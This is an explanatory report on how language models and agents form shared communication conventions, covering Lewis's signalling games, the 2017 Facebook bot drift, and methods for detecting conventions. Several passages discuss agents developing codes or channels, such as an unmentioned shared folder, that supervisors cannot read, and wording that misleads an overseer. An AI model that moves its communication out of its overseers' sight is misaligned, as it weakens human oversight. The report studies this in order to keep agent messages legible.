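# Unanticipated communication conventions among language models and between models and people

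## What a communication convention is and when it counts as unanticipated

A communication convention is a regular way of exchanging messages that the parties follow because they expect it of each other, though another way would have worked as well. Answering the telephone with "hello" is an example. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also come to share conventions when they exchange many messages with each other or with the same person. Developers write some of these conventions into the models' instructions. Others arise as a by-product of the exchange, and these are unanticipated if the developers did not specify them, ask for them, or list them among the behaviours they expected.

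### Models, agents and memory

A language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text, and it produces a reply by repeating that step. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on a very large body of human writing. After release, the weights ordinarily stay the same no matter what people type.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Models readily adapt to this text without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a user has twice written "RB" for "the Rotterdam branch", the model will probably write "RB" in its next answer too.

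In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and can send or read messages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides such a system into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and starts the next round without waiting for a person. Many harnesses also store notes or files that the agent writes and copy them into the context window in a later session, which would otherwise begin without them. The field long emphasized learning during training, but van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for learning while the model is in use. Through this later learning, a habit of communication can form after the developers have finished their work.

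### Arbitrary but stable

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which uses a telephone rule as an example. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the exchange used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Both speakers wanted to resume, but one had to ring back while the other waited. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. New residents learned it from others or from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended.

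Suppose each speaker gets 1 point if the call resumes and 0 if it does not. Both get their point if the first caller rings and the other waits, or the reverse. Each of these combinations is what game theorists call an equilibrium, because neither speaker could do better by changing course alone. The rule is arbitrary because both combinations earn the same points. It is still stable, because a resident who expects the others to follow it has good reason to follow it too, and each restored call strengthens that expectation.

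Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. He later added that the members must know all this about each other, and that a different regularity could have served the same purpose.

Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition, and two of their objections bear on language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher Tyler Burge denied that the parties need to know of any alternative. An isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention, since they could have learned another with about the same effort. This objection is helpful because it makes the definition depend less on the parties' psychology.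 Other critics hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees. Even in Oberlin, the actual rule had a slight advantage, because the original caller was more likely to remember the number. A model trained on human writing is biased in many such ways, so two agents that shorten "database" are more likely to arrive at "DB" than at "QX". Their use of "DB" would be less arbitrary than the result of a coin toss, but it may still be a convention.

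When one of the parties is a program, "expects" need only mean that earlier messages make the conforming reply more probable, and that different earlier messages would have made a different reply more probable. This definition excludes habits that the parties merely share. For example, two copies of one model may both answer in bullet points because they had the same training. If one copy switched to paragraphs and the other kept using bullet points regardless, the bullet points were not a convention between them.

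### What can become conventional, and where it resides

At least four features of an exchange can become conventional. Abbreviations such as "RB" stand for a longer phrase, which an outsider can usually recover from the start of the conversation. Coined terms don't stand for a longer phrase, so if a group of agents calls a recurring software fault "the Tuesday bug", a newcomer must learn from use what the name covers. Rules of exchange settle who speaks, who waits and how a sender marks a request. The Oberlin rule is one of these, since it fixed who would ring but not what anybody said. Parties can also settle on a channel, each using it because the others do. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents communicated through a shared folder that their instructions had not mentioned.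 Someone who scans messages for odd words will catch many abbreviations and coined terms, but will miss a rule about waiting and everything in a folder that nobody thought to open.

How long a convention lasts and who shares it depend on where it is stored. If developers train a convention into the weights, deliberately or not, every copy of the model has it in every conversation until they retrain. A convention that exists only in the current conversation disappears with the context window, and a fresh copy of the same model starts without it.

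Notes and files outlast the conversation, so they can pass a convention to agents that took no part in forming it, much as new arrivals in Oberlin learned the telephone rule from their neighbours. They can even support a convention with only one party. *Convention* describes regularities in a group, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophical note, argues that a single individual can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. An agent that writes "RB" in its notes on Monday and has to act on them on Friday, without Monday's conversation, must coordinate with itself in much the same way.

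### Three senses of "unanticipated"

"Unanticipated" can mean that nobody specified the convention, nobody predicted it, or nobody noticed it. A convention can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveys 181 publications on communication that develops among artificial agents "without being explicitly pre-programmed". Most people in that field try to produce a language of some kind, so they predict that one will appear even though they do not specify its words. The definition at the start of this section is narrower because it also excludes whatever the developers asked for or listed as expected.

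An unanticipated convention does not necessarily go unnoticed. A team may spot one within an hour and miss another for months because it looks like ordinary English. For example, two agents might come to use "checked" to mean "opened the file". Their messages would still be grammatical, but a supervisor who took "checked" to mean "read the file and found no errors" would be misinformed.

A convention can be illegible and still be anticipated. *When LLMs Develop Languages*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a method in which several models create compact notations for their own reasoning, whether or not people can read them. The method keeps the notations that give correct answers in fewer words. An outsider might find these notations baffling, but the researchers set out to produce them.

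A message can be illegible to an outsider without being meant to conceal anything. The parties may share a history that the outsider lacks, as families and hospital staff do, and use short forms to save effort. One way to tell such shorthand from deliberate concealment is to ask what would change if the outsider were given a glossary. Colleagues using shorthand would lose nothing, whereas parties with something to hide would need a new code. This may be hard to judge from the messages alone, and both kinds of message can be equally unreadable to a person who must supervise agents. The remedies differ, though, and in the best-known episode in this area a mild one was enough.

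### The Facebook negotiation bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained bots to bargain. (The first author is Mike Lewis, not the philosopher.) In the task, two parties see the same five to seven books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the objects, totalling 10 points, and the two must agree in writing on who gets what. If their final answers conflict, both score zero. The team collected 5,808 dialogues between people doing this task and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

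Bots trained by imitation were fluent but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The bot bargained with another bot, and after each negotiation the training procedure compared its score with a running average of earlier scores. The procedure made the words the bot had used more probable if the score was above that average and less probable if it was below.

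In some early experiments both bots learned at the same time, and their English became ungrammatical. The reward depended only on the deal, so an ungrammatical string did not reduce it as long as the other bot, whose weights were also changing, responded usefully. One bot produced the line "i can i i everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told a reporter that a speaker who says "the" five times might mean five copies of an item, and he compared this to the shorthands that human communities create.

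How much of the output was shorthand is less certain than the retellings suggest. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a similar line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". But The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reprinted a longer extract in which one bot repeats "to me" seven or eight times in every line, and the reporter called it nonsense. The paper mentions the divergence only to explain a choice of method. A convincing case for a convention would need a test of whether the second bot acted on the number of repetitions, not just a plausible translation.

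The researchers responded by freezing the bot that imitated people, so that only its partner learned, and by giving the learner another round of imitation on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement. The reinforced bot was still slightly worse than the imitating bot at predicting real human messages. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitating bot, though Lewis and colleagues note that different bargaining choices could account for some of the difference. The resulting bots could negotiate with people in English, and Facebook reported that most of those people did not realise they were talking to a machine.

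In mid-July 2017, the news outlet Fast Co. Design published a sober account of the drift. By the end of the month, headlines claimed that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down bots that had invented their own language. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes. But he confirmed that the team had stopped the experiments in which the English drifted, and the shutdown story probably grew from that. Business Standard (2017) reported that Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

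"Secret language" is a poor description. The bots hid nothing, since the researchers had the transcripts, saw the problem and explained it to a journalist with a one-line example. A few odd devices for dividing up hats also fall well short of a language. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, told The Register that agents with such limited tasks end up with codes that are "never language-like", which is a little too strong. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) had already described agents that began with no human language and came to use separate symbols for places, actions and each other. In some settings they left out words that the context made clear. But those agents, too, had a handful of symbols and a small simulated world.

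Earlier work of this kind also makes it harder to say whether the Facebook drift was unanticipated. Nobody had asked for it, and Kahn says the bots had no incentive to stick to English, but Mike Lewis told Snopes that it was not "particularly surprising". The first occurrence still fits the definition reasonably well. A team that repeated the set-up after June 2017, with both bots learning and no reward for English, would have had good reason to expect it.

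The episode is an imperfect guide to present-day agents, because the 2017 drift happened through changes to the models' weights. Kahn contrasts this with the agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which run on released models whose weights no longer change. These agents can still influence one another, because a post enters the context window of every agent that reads it. Batra told Kahn that the models' training data no doubt included coverage of Batra's own experiment. An agent that writes about wanting a private language may therefore be repeating that coverage.

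## Why repeated exchange produces shared and sometimes opaque signals

The theory of how a signal acquires a shared meaning is much older than language models. In *Convention*, David Lewis described a game in which a sender and a receiver start without a code and do well only if they come to share one. Philosophers and linguists have since worked out when players of such games arrive at a code and what kind of code is likely.

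### Lewis's signalling game

Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* explains the game through Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere has to prepare the right defence, but he can see only the lanterns in the belfry. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it.

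In the terms of the game, the sexton is the sender and Revere the receiver. The troops' route is the state, the lanterns are the signal and the defence is the act. Each player's strategy is a complete plan. The sexton has four: the two codes, and two plans that ignore the route (always one lantern, always two). Revere also has four, since he can read the lanterns in either way or ignore them and always defend the same side. Suppose that land and sea are equally likely, and that both players get 1 point for the right defence and 0 for the wrong one. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, give the average payoff for each of the 16 pairs of strategies, which for the lanterns looks like this:

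| Sexton's plan | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere always defends land | Revere always defends the sea side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two pairs of plans always succeed, two always fail and twelve succeed half the time. A pair that always succeeds is an equilibrium because a player who changes plan alone loses points. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends land, neither gains or loses by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but a much less stable one.

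The number of perfect codes grows quickly with the number of states. If there are n states and n signals, the first state can take any of the n signals, the second any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. There are therefore n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, which is 2 for two states, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) gives the formula for m signals when m is larger than n as m!/(m − n)!. Two agents coding five messages as single letters of the English alphabet would have 7,893,600 codes to choose from. All of these codes have the same payoff, so the agents benefit from sharing a code, but the payoffs don't favor any particular one.

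An outsider who cracks a code may still not learn exactly what its signals mean. Lepore and Stone note that one lantern could be a report ("the British are coming by land") or an order ("prepare the land defences"). The sexton and Revere would behave the same way in either case.

### How players arrive at one code

People could not have settled the first conventions of language by discussion, because discussion requires a language. In Lewis's account, as Lepore and Stone describe it, conventions can form without discussion. The first time two people face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them. They succeed more often than they would by chance, because the same option tends to occur to both, and each success is a precedent for the next attempt.

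Huttegger and colleagues asked whether a code would form even among players who never reason. They imagined a large population of senders and another of receivers, with each individual following a fixed plan. Plans with above-average payoffs spread by imitation or reproduction. If x is the share of senders who follow a plan, W is that plan's payoff and A is the average payoff of all senders, then x grows at the rate x(W − A). The same rule applies to receivers.

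A small imbalance is enough to start the process. Suppose that 26% of receivers read one lantern as land, 24% read it as sea, and the other half ignore the lanterns and are right half the time. A sender who uses one lantern for land earns 0.26 + 0.25 = 0.51, while a sender with the opposite code earns 0.49. The first code spreads among senders, which raises the payoff of the receivers who read it correctly. Those receivers then become more common, which favours the first code further. If the percentages were reversed, the other code would win. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture ends in one of the two perfect codes.

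The result is weaker in more complicated cases. Brian Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but later retracted this in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. With three equally likely states, about 4.7% of random starting points lead to a code in which one signal covers two states and the other two signals are synonyms for the third. Players with this code succeed two-thirds of the time, and no small change improves that rate.

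Unequal probabilities cause a different failure. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores all signals and prepares for that state is right 90% of the time, and a population can get stuck with this strategy. Skyrms reports that occasional random changes of plan help with both problems. In simulations, they removed the ambiguous three-state codes. With two states, they guarantee a working code as long as the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. A signal for a rare event can also survive if missing the event does enough harm, as with an approaching predator. By the same reasoning, agents that nearly always report "no problem" may never develop a reliable signal for a problem unless missing one harms them.

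Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *David Lewis in the lab*, had small groups of people play signalling games and found that they quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant. Theory and experiment both support the prediction that a code will usually form, but neither shows which code it will be.

### When a short code pays

Lewis gives an example in which a message shrinks to nothing. Two people who must meet every week at first make a new appointment each time. After they have met at the same place and hour for a few weeks, one of them just says "See you here next week". Later they say nothing and both turn up.

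The basic signalling game gives agents no reason to shorten their messages, because length doesn't affect the payoff. Suppose the payoff is the success rate minus 0.001 points per character. A 150-character message that works 98% of the time then earns 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. A 5-character code loses only 0.005 to the length penalty, so it does better if it works more than 83.5% of the time. Even a code that fails one time in ten would beat the longer message, which fails one time in fifty. The size of the penalty is only illustrative, but agents face real pressure to shorten messages when their operator pays by the amount of text, when the context window is nearly full, or when their instructions tell them to be brief.

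The pair also loses some points, C, when it first agrees on a new code. If each later round gains g points, the pair recovers the loss after C/g rounds. Suppose one agent defines the code in a 200-character message, which deducts 0.2 points. A code that works 95% of the time nets 0.945 points per round, 0.115 more than the long message, so the pair recovers the loss by the second round. If the code works only 85% of the time, the gain is 0.015 points per round and recovery takes 14 rounds.

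Developing a code by trial and error loses more points. Ten rounds in which the receiver guesses right half the time would net 0.495 points each instead of 0.83, a total loss of 3.35. Even with the 95% code, the pair would need another 30 rounds to make up that loss. Two agents therefore have little reason to develop a code this way if they will exchange only a handful of messages, but good reason if they will exchange hundreds.

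These sums include no term for other readers, so the short code has the higher payoff whether or not a supervisor can follow it. A code can therefore become opaque without anyone intending to hide anything. If the payoff included a further 0.15 points for each message that a supervisor could read unaided, the long message would net 0.98, and an unreadable code would have to work more than 98.5% of the time to beat it.

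When length matters, some codes are better than others. Suppose a pair sends one message 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and has one 1-character signal and one 5-character signal. The average length is 1.4 characters if the common message has the short signal, and 4.6 if it has the long one. But the better assignment is worth only 0.0032 points more per round, and an agent that switched to it alone would be misunderstood every time, so a slightly wasteful code can last. Lewis made the general point that the alternatives "do not have to be equally good", as long as each party is ready to do its part if the others do.

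### Compressibility and expressivity

A code that used one letter for everything would take the least effort to use, but it could not distinguish one meaning from another. Linguists who study language evolution describe a similar tension between two pressures. Compressibility favours languages that a learner can summarise in a few rules, and expressivity favours different signals for different meanings. Compressibility differs from brevity, because a list of a thousand unrelated two-letter codes has very short messages but cannot be summarised in a few rules.

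Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, distinguish three kinds of language, which these invented words illustrate:

| Meaning | Degenerate | Holistic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | wapo | wapo | wapo |
| Red square | wapo | gule | wame |
| Blue circle | wapo | heki | nipo |
| Blue square | wapo | muna | nime |

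The degenerate language is easy to learn but conveys no information. The holistic one is expressive, but learners must memorise each word separately. In the compositional language, "wa" means red and "po" means circle, so a learner can work out new words from familiar parts. With three features that each have ten values, a holistic language needs 1,000 words, while a compositional one needs 30 parts.

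Smith and colleagues built a simulation with four meanings and four words, which allows 4⁴ = 256 languages. The simulated learners preferred languages with a short description. Each pair learned from 20 examples and then talked for 40 rounds. Every simulation began with a holistic language. The team varied whether speakers avoided ambiguous words, and whether a new pair took over after each set of conversations or the same pair continued.

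*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) found that compositional languages, which build signals from reusable parts, took over only when new learners kept arriving and speakers avoided ambiguity. This held in both simulations and laboratory experiments with people. When new learners kept arriving but speakers did not avoid ambiguity, most languages became degenerate, using the same signal for many meanings. When one pair continued and did avoid ambiguity, the holistic language, which has a separate, unrelated signal for each meaning, survived because each partner's use of it kept confirming it to the other.

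Kirby, Cornish and Smith ran an earlier test with people in 2008. Each participant learned made-up words for 27 moving shapes, and the next participant learned from that person's answers. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) includes a re-analysis of the results. Within ten generations, the 27 distinct words had fallen to between two and five. In a second version, the experimenters removed any word that stood for several shapes before passing the list on, and the languages kept an average of 0.59 words per meaning, or about 16 words for 27 shapes. This average suggests that many of these languages could not express every distinction, although Smith and colleagues describe them as able to. They were still far more expressive than the first group.

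Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this kind of transmission iterated learning, in which people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way. It favours reusable parts because learners never observe the whole language. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", a phrase that never occurs in Google's collection of digitised books. Readers still understand it because they know both words and how adjectives combine with nouns. Learners can use the parts of a compositional word to rebuild it even if they have never heard it, but a holistic word, which has no meaningful parts, disappears if no learner hears it. In simulations, compositional structure developed faster when each learner saw fewer examples, up to a limit.

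Researchers disagree about whether a language needs new generations of learners to develop structure. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people talk in changing pairs and found that compositional languages emerged without new learners. Changing partners may create a pressure similar to that from new learners, since remembering a different word for each partner is hard. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) cites this memory limit as an explanation for why larger communities tend to have more systematic languages.

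The trade-off suggests that a group's history should affect how opaque its code becomes. Two agents that work together for a long time and keep their full history have little reason to make their code learnable. A group that often adds new agents, each with only a sample of old messages to learn from, has more reason to use regular parts, which would also help a human reader. But memory limits probably affect models less than people, because a model can keep a list of several hundred arbitrary codes in its context window and look each one up.

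### How a model can do this without retraining

The players in these theories change from round to round, through imitation, reproduction or learning. A released model's weights stay fixed, so only the text in its context window can change, but that may be enough to produce a shared signal. Suppose two agents check stock records, and the first writes, "The stock count at the Rotterdam branch does not match Tuesday's invoice." After several such messages, a model that continues the conversation is likely to shorten the sentence, as human writers do when they repeat themselves, and might write "RB count off, Tue inv". The other agent still has the long versions in its context and can use them to work out the short one. If it responds correctly, its reply also becomes part of the text, and both agents are more likely to use the short form.

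Rewards and penalties can influence this process only through the text. A model with fixed weights will not respond to a penalty of 0.001 points per character if the penalty appears in neither its instructions nor the running score, although it may shorten its messages out of habit. If the early messages that explain "RB" drop out of the context window while the code remains in use, a new agent or a human reader will have no definition to consult.

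*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) showed that models can learn and reshape a small language through in-context learning alone. In the experiment, Meta's Llama 3 70B played a referential game, where the receiver must pick out the object the sender describes. The prompt listed random words such as "watopo" and "nafa" for 15 objects, and recorded whether the last exchange about each object had succeeded. After each exchange, the researchers' program replaced the object's word with the one the sender had just used.

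Over four rounds of 30 exchanges, the words became more regular. Similar objects came to have more similar words, and the agents reused more pieces of words. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues passed the languages to new agents, the words became easier to learn, as they had in experiments with people. But the vocabularies sometimes became degenerate in a way the researchers considered unlike human language. When the models had to write out an object's word, they got it right only 45% of the time, even though the word was in the prompt. The researchers welcomed these errors as a source of variation.

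This is good evidence that fixed weights don't prevent models from developing shared signals. It is weaker evidence about everyday agents, because the program maintained the vocabulary for the models and the starting words were nonsense, whereas agents that start with English already have a working language.

### What the theory leaves out

Players in Lewis's signalling game start with meaningless signals and succeed half the time, whereas models start with a shared human language and, in the standard example, may succeed almost every time from the first message. Peters and colleagues draw a similar contrast between agents that build a language through interaction and models that learn one from text. For models that learn from text, the main question is how far they will move away from English, which the signalling game was not designed to answer. Agents can also use English to define a code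 openly, which the inventors of the first language could not do.

Copies of one model share a language and also tend to choose the same words. Suppose two agents must each choose one of ten abbreviations for "database" before exchanging any messages. If they choose uniformly at random, they will match 10% of the time. If they are copies of a model that picks "DB" nine times in ten, they will match about 81% of the time.

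A match of this kind is a shared habit, not a convention. Lepore and Stone give the example of honeybees, which signal the direction of nectar by dancing but may have no real alternative to the dance they inherited. Copies of a model are more flexible, so they can also form conventions.

The shared habits make those conventions harder to identify. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that when idealised learners each learn from the one before, their beliefs converge over time on whatever they were inclined to believe at the start. An experiment with people found the same pattern. Later participants arrived at a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relation between two quantities the first participant had learned. A long chain of copies of one model might likewise drift towards that model's habits, and an observer could easily mistake the result for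 a convention the group had worked out. Models from different developers probably have fewer habits in common, so if they came to share an odd abbreviation, it would be better evidence that the exchange had produced it.

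## How researchers detect and measure a convention

An odd abbreviation in a transcript may be a convention, a habit both agents had from the start, or a slip that happened to recur. Reading the transcript is rarely enough to tell which. Researchers also need to know how the parties communicated before they had any shared history, and to test whether communication suffers when something changes, such as the partner or the history.

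### Recording every channel

The record should cover every place where one agent can leave something for another to find, including notes, shared files and file names. Researchers partly choose what counts as a message. In the experiment with a shared folder, Eichhorn and colleagues counted each piece of prose that an agent wrote to a file but left out standalone datasets. One agent shared a dataset without writing any prose, so it added nothing to the count. This rule makes sense for counting messages, but a researcher looking for conventions would also want the dataset, because agents can settle on a file format or a way of naming files.

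Researchers also need to know which agents read which messages. Eichhorn and colleagues ran other trials with a message board and logged readers separately from posters. In two conditions, copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 posted reports that no other copy read. Those reports could not show a convention between the copies, however uniform they looked, because no reader's behaviour depended on them. An agent may also read a report without using it, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record whether agents used what they retrieved.

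The record should also include the agents' instructions, because the messages alone don't show whether the agents were told to develop a convention. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a signalling game in which the sender is instructed to develop consistent conventions and to reuse the same code for the same type of object. A regular code in those transcripts may well be a convention, but it is not an unanticipated one.

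### The baseline, and what should change

The simplest baseline is the parties' first encounter. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten ambiguous figures to each other. Each figure appeared once in every block of ten rounds. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 played together, the receiver chose correctly 56% of the time in the first block and 99% by the fourth. Jones and colleagues take the low start as a sign that the copies built conventions during the game rather than merely describing things alike from the outset. This is reasonable, although the copies might also have become better at the task in general. Adding new figures late in the game would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy on the new figures fell back towards 56%, the gain would have come from the descriptions the pair had already worked out.

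Shared habits can make this baseline high. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models to invent codes for sets of ten images. In one condition, the codes had to be unreadable to outsiders, and the sender and receiver each invented one without seeing the other's. When the images were flags, two copies of GPT-4o still identified the right one up to 71% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Pairs of different models did about 30 points worse on average. The copies had exchanged nothing before the test, so their success could not have come from a convention they had built together.

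After measuring the baseline, researchers look for messages that become shorter and more consistent while the receiver continues to act correctly. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. The GPT-5 pairs only went from 58 words to 56, but they reused more of their wording than people did. A pair may therefore have a convention even if its messages don't get shorter.

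Jones and colleagues measured consistency with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two descriptions share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Suppose a sender first writes "the kneeling man with a hat" and later just "kneeling man". The descriptions share two of six words, so the similarity is only 0.33, even though the sender has only shortened the same description. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) avoids this problem with a word novelty rate, which counts added or replaced words but ignores deletions, so "kneeling man" would score 0.

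Researchers need to interpret novelty together with message length. In that study, models trained to be both successful and brief reused earlier words in increasingly short messages. Models trained only to succeed also had a low novelty rate, but they repeated whole messages. Google's Gemma 3 12B, without this training, got its meaning across but kept changing its wording, and the paper concludes that it formed no convention. Repetition alone is harder to interpret, because a model may copy text from its context whether or not its partner relies on that text.

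A shrinking vocabulary can also mean that the code is becoming degenerate, with one signal used for several meanings. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* uses the ratio of signals to meanings to detect this. If two agents report on 20 branches but now use only four abbreviations, the ratio is 0.2. Overall accuracy can hide the problem when agents send one message most of the time, so researchers should check success separately for each meaning.

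Counting invented words is less informative. Carmeli and colleagues looked up each word in a dictionary database and in a language-processing program's vocabulary, and called it new if it appeared in neither. By this measure "blorple" and "Surfdog", both invented by GPT-4o, are equally new, but most readers could guess what "Surfdog" refers to. The method would also miss an ordinary word with a new meaning, such as "checked" used to mean "opened the file".

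### Testing whether the regularity is shared

Suppose two agents that check stock records now write "RB count off" and understand each other 95% of the time. Several explanations would fit this result, and each of the following tests can rule out some of them.

**Swapping partners** helps researchers find out who shares a code. Suppose two agents succeed 95% of the time, and one of them is then paired with an agent from a separate group. If success falls to 60%, the code probably belonged to the original pair or group. If it stays at 95%, either both groups arrived at the same code or the message needed no code. Researchers can also pair an agent with a copy of itself that has the same history, to test whether it understands its own signals. It might not, because two agents may understand each other even if each uses a different code for sending. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study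 of agents that learn to communicate from scratch, treats interchangeability, the ability of any agent to send and receive the same signals, as a separate property to measure.

**Removing the history** shows whether the code depends on earlier exchanges. If the agent still writes "RB" with no trace of those exchanges, the abbreviation probably comes from its weights or instructions. The removal has to include any saved notes. Some of the agents in *From Signals to Structure* could keep a notebook of up to 150 words or a codebook with ten entries, so deleting only their conversation would leave the code in place. But if everything is deleted, the agent also loses facts about the task and may fail for that reason. A fairer comparison would replace the old messages with full English sentences that contain the same facts.

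**Giving the messages to a fresh model** shows how much a reader can work out without the history. Carmeli and colleagues ran a similar test with codes they had asked for. When the receiver did not know that the sender was using a special language, accuracy fell by about 10 to 15 points on flags and 30 to 40 points on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, so those receivers evidently understood part of the code. Repeating the test with a sample of old messages can show whether a code is easy to learn, even if it is opaque at first. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that new agents could learn an established language from usage alone.

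**Giving the messages to human readers** tests whether people can understand them, which can differ a great deal from whether models can. In *GlossoGen*, new agents learned languages that humans could not understand. Having readers do the receiver's task is better than asking whether they understand, because someone who reads "checked" in its usual sense will confidently say yes even if the models use it differently. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a summary of the same project, suggests a stricter standard, interoperability, which requires that a person could take over from an agent when needed.

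**Checking for prior knowledge** means testing whether the pattern was already in the training data. Developers seldom publish that data in full, so researchers usually have to test indirectly. Carmeli and colleagues used made-up flags alongside real ones, because a model can identify the French flag by writing "France" without describing it. For an abbreviation, a researcher could ask 100 fresh copies of the model to shorten "the Rotterdam branch". If 90 of them write "RB", two agents both writing "RB" is weak evidence of a convention. The evidence would be stronger if separate groups of the same model, given the same task, settled on different abbreviations and kept to them, as should happen with an arbitrary convention. Researchers disagree about how far models recognise the tests from training.

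The most direct test of meaning is to alter a message before it arrives. If changing "RB" to "AB" makes the receiver open the Amsterdam records, the receiver is acting on those letters. A researcher could have tested the Facebook bots by removing two of the repetitions and checking whether the receiving bot acted as if the message meant two fewer items.

### Topographic similarity

Researchers often measure how compositional a code is by its topographic similarity, the correlation between the distances between meanings and the distances between their signals. It is 1 when signals differ exactly in proportion to their meanings, about 0 when there is no relation, and negative when similar meanings tend to have dissimilar signals.

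Suppose a pair uses "ka" for a red circle, "ki" for a red square, "ma" for a blue circle and "mi" for a blue square. The distance between two meanings is the number of features that differ, and the distance between two signals is the number of letters that differ. The last column shows what happens if the pair swaps the two blue signals, so that "mi" means a blue circle and "ma" a blue square.

| Pair of meanings | Distance in meaning | Distance in signal, original code | Distance in signal, after the swap |
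|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original code has a topographic similarity of 1 because its signal distances match the meaning distances in every row. For the swapped code, each column still averages 4/3. The products of each row's two differences from that average add up to −2/3. The squared differences in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5.

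The swapped code works just as well for anyone who knows it. "k" still means red and "m" still means blue, but the vowels no longer have constant meanings. A low score does not show that a pair lacks a convention, or even that its code lacks reusable parts. A high score can also occur by chance when there are few meanings. Of the 24 ways to assign these four signals, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so a third of randomly chosen codes would get a perfect score. Researchers can guard against this by using more meanings and comparing the score with those of shuffled codes.

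*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) lists 26 studies that use the measure. Most calculate signal distance by counting the symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one signal into the other. This works poorly for languages with synonyms, free word order or negation. For example, "Rotterdam count wrong" and "error in RB tally" look very different but mean nearly the same thing. "Count is off" and "count is not off" look similar but have opposite meanings. Bailey and colleagues suggest trying distances that ignore word order, such as one based on Jaccard similarity. This would help with reordered words but not with synonyms or negation.

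They also recommend testing whether agents can communicate about new combinations of familiar features. In the example, the researcher would keep blue squares out of the game until the end, then check whether the sender produces "mi" and the receiver understands it. This tests both agents, whereas topographic similarity describes only the sender's signals. But a failure would not prove that the code lacks parts, and in one study in the survey, a language whose messages had to be memorised whole generalised no worse than one with reusable words.

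Both methods are easiest to use in a laboratory game, where researchers know what each message is supposed to convey. In an open conversation, they would first have to decide what the agents were talking about, and a mistake about that would affect every distance they calculated.

### Labelling what messages do

Dialogue-act annotation labels what an utterance does, regardless of its topic or wording. A widely used scheme, DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers), distinguishes forward-looking functions, which affect what comes next, from backward-looking functions, which respond to something earlier. For example, the message "RB count off, resend?" contains an assertion and a request. The reply "ok, 5 min" accepts the request and makes a commitment.

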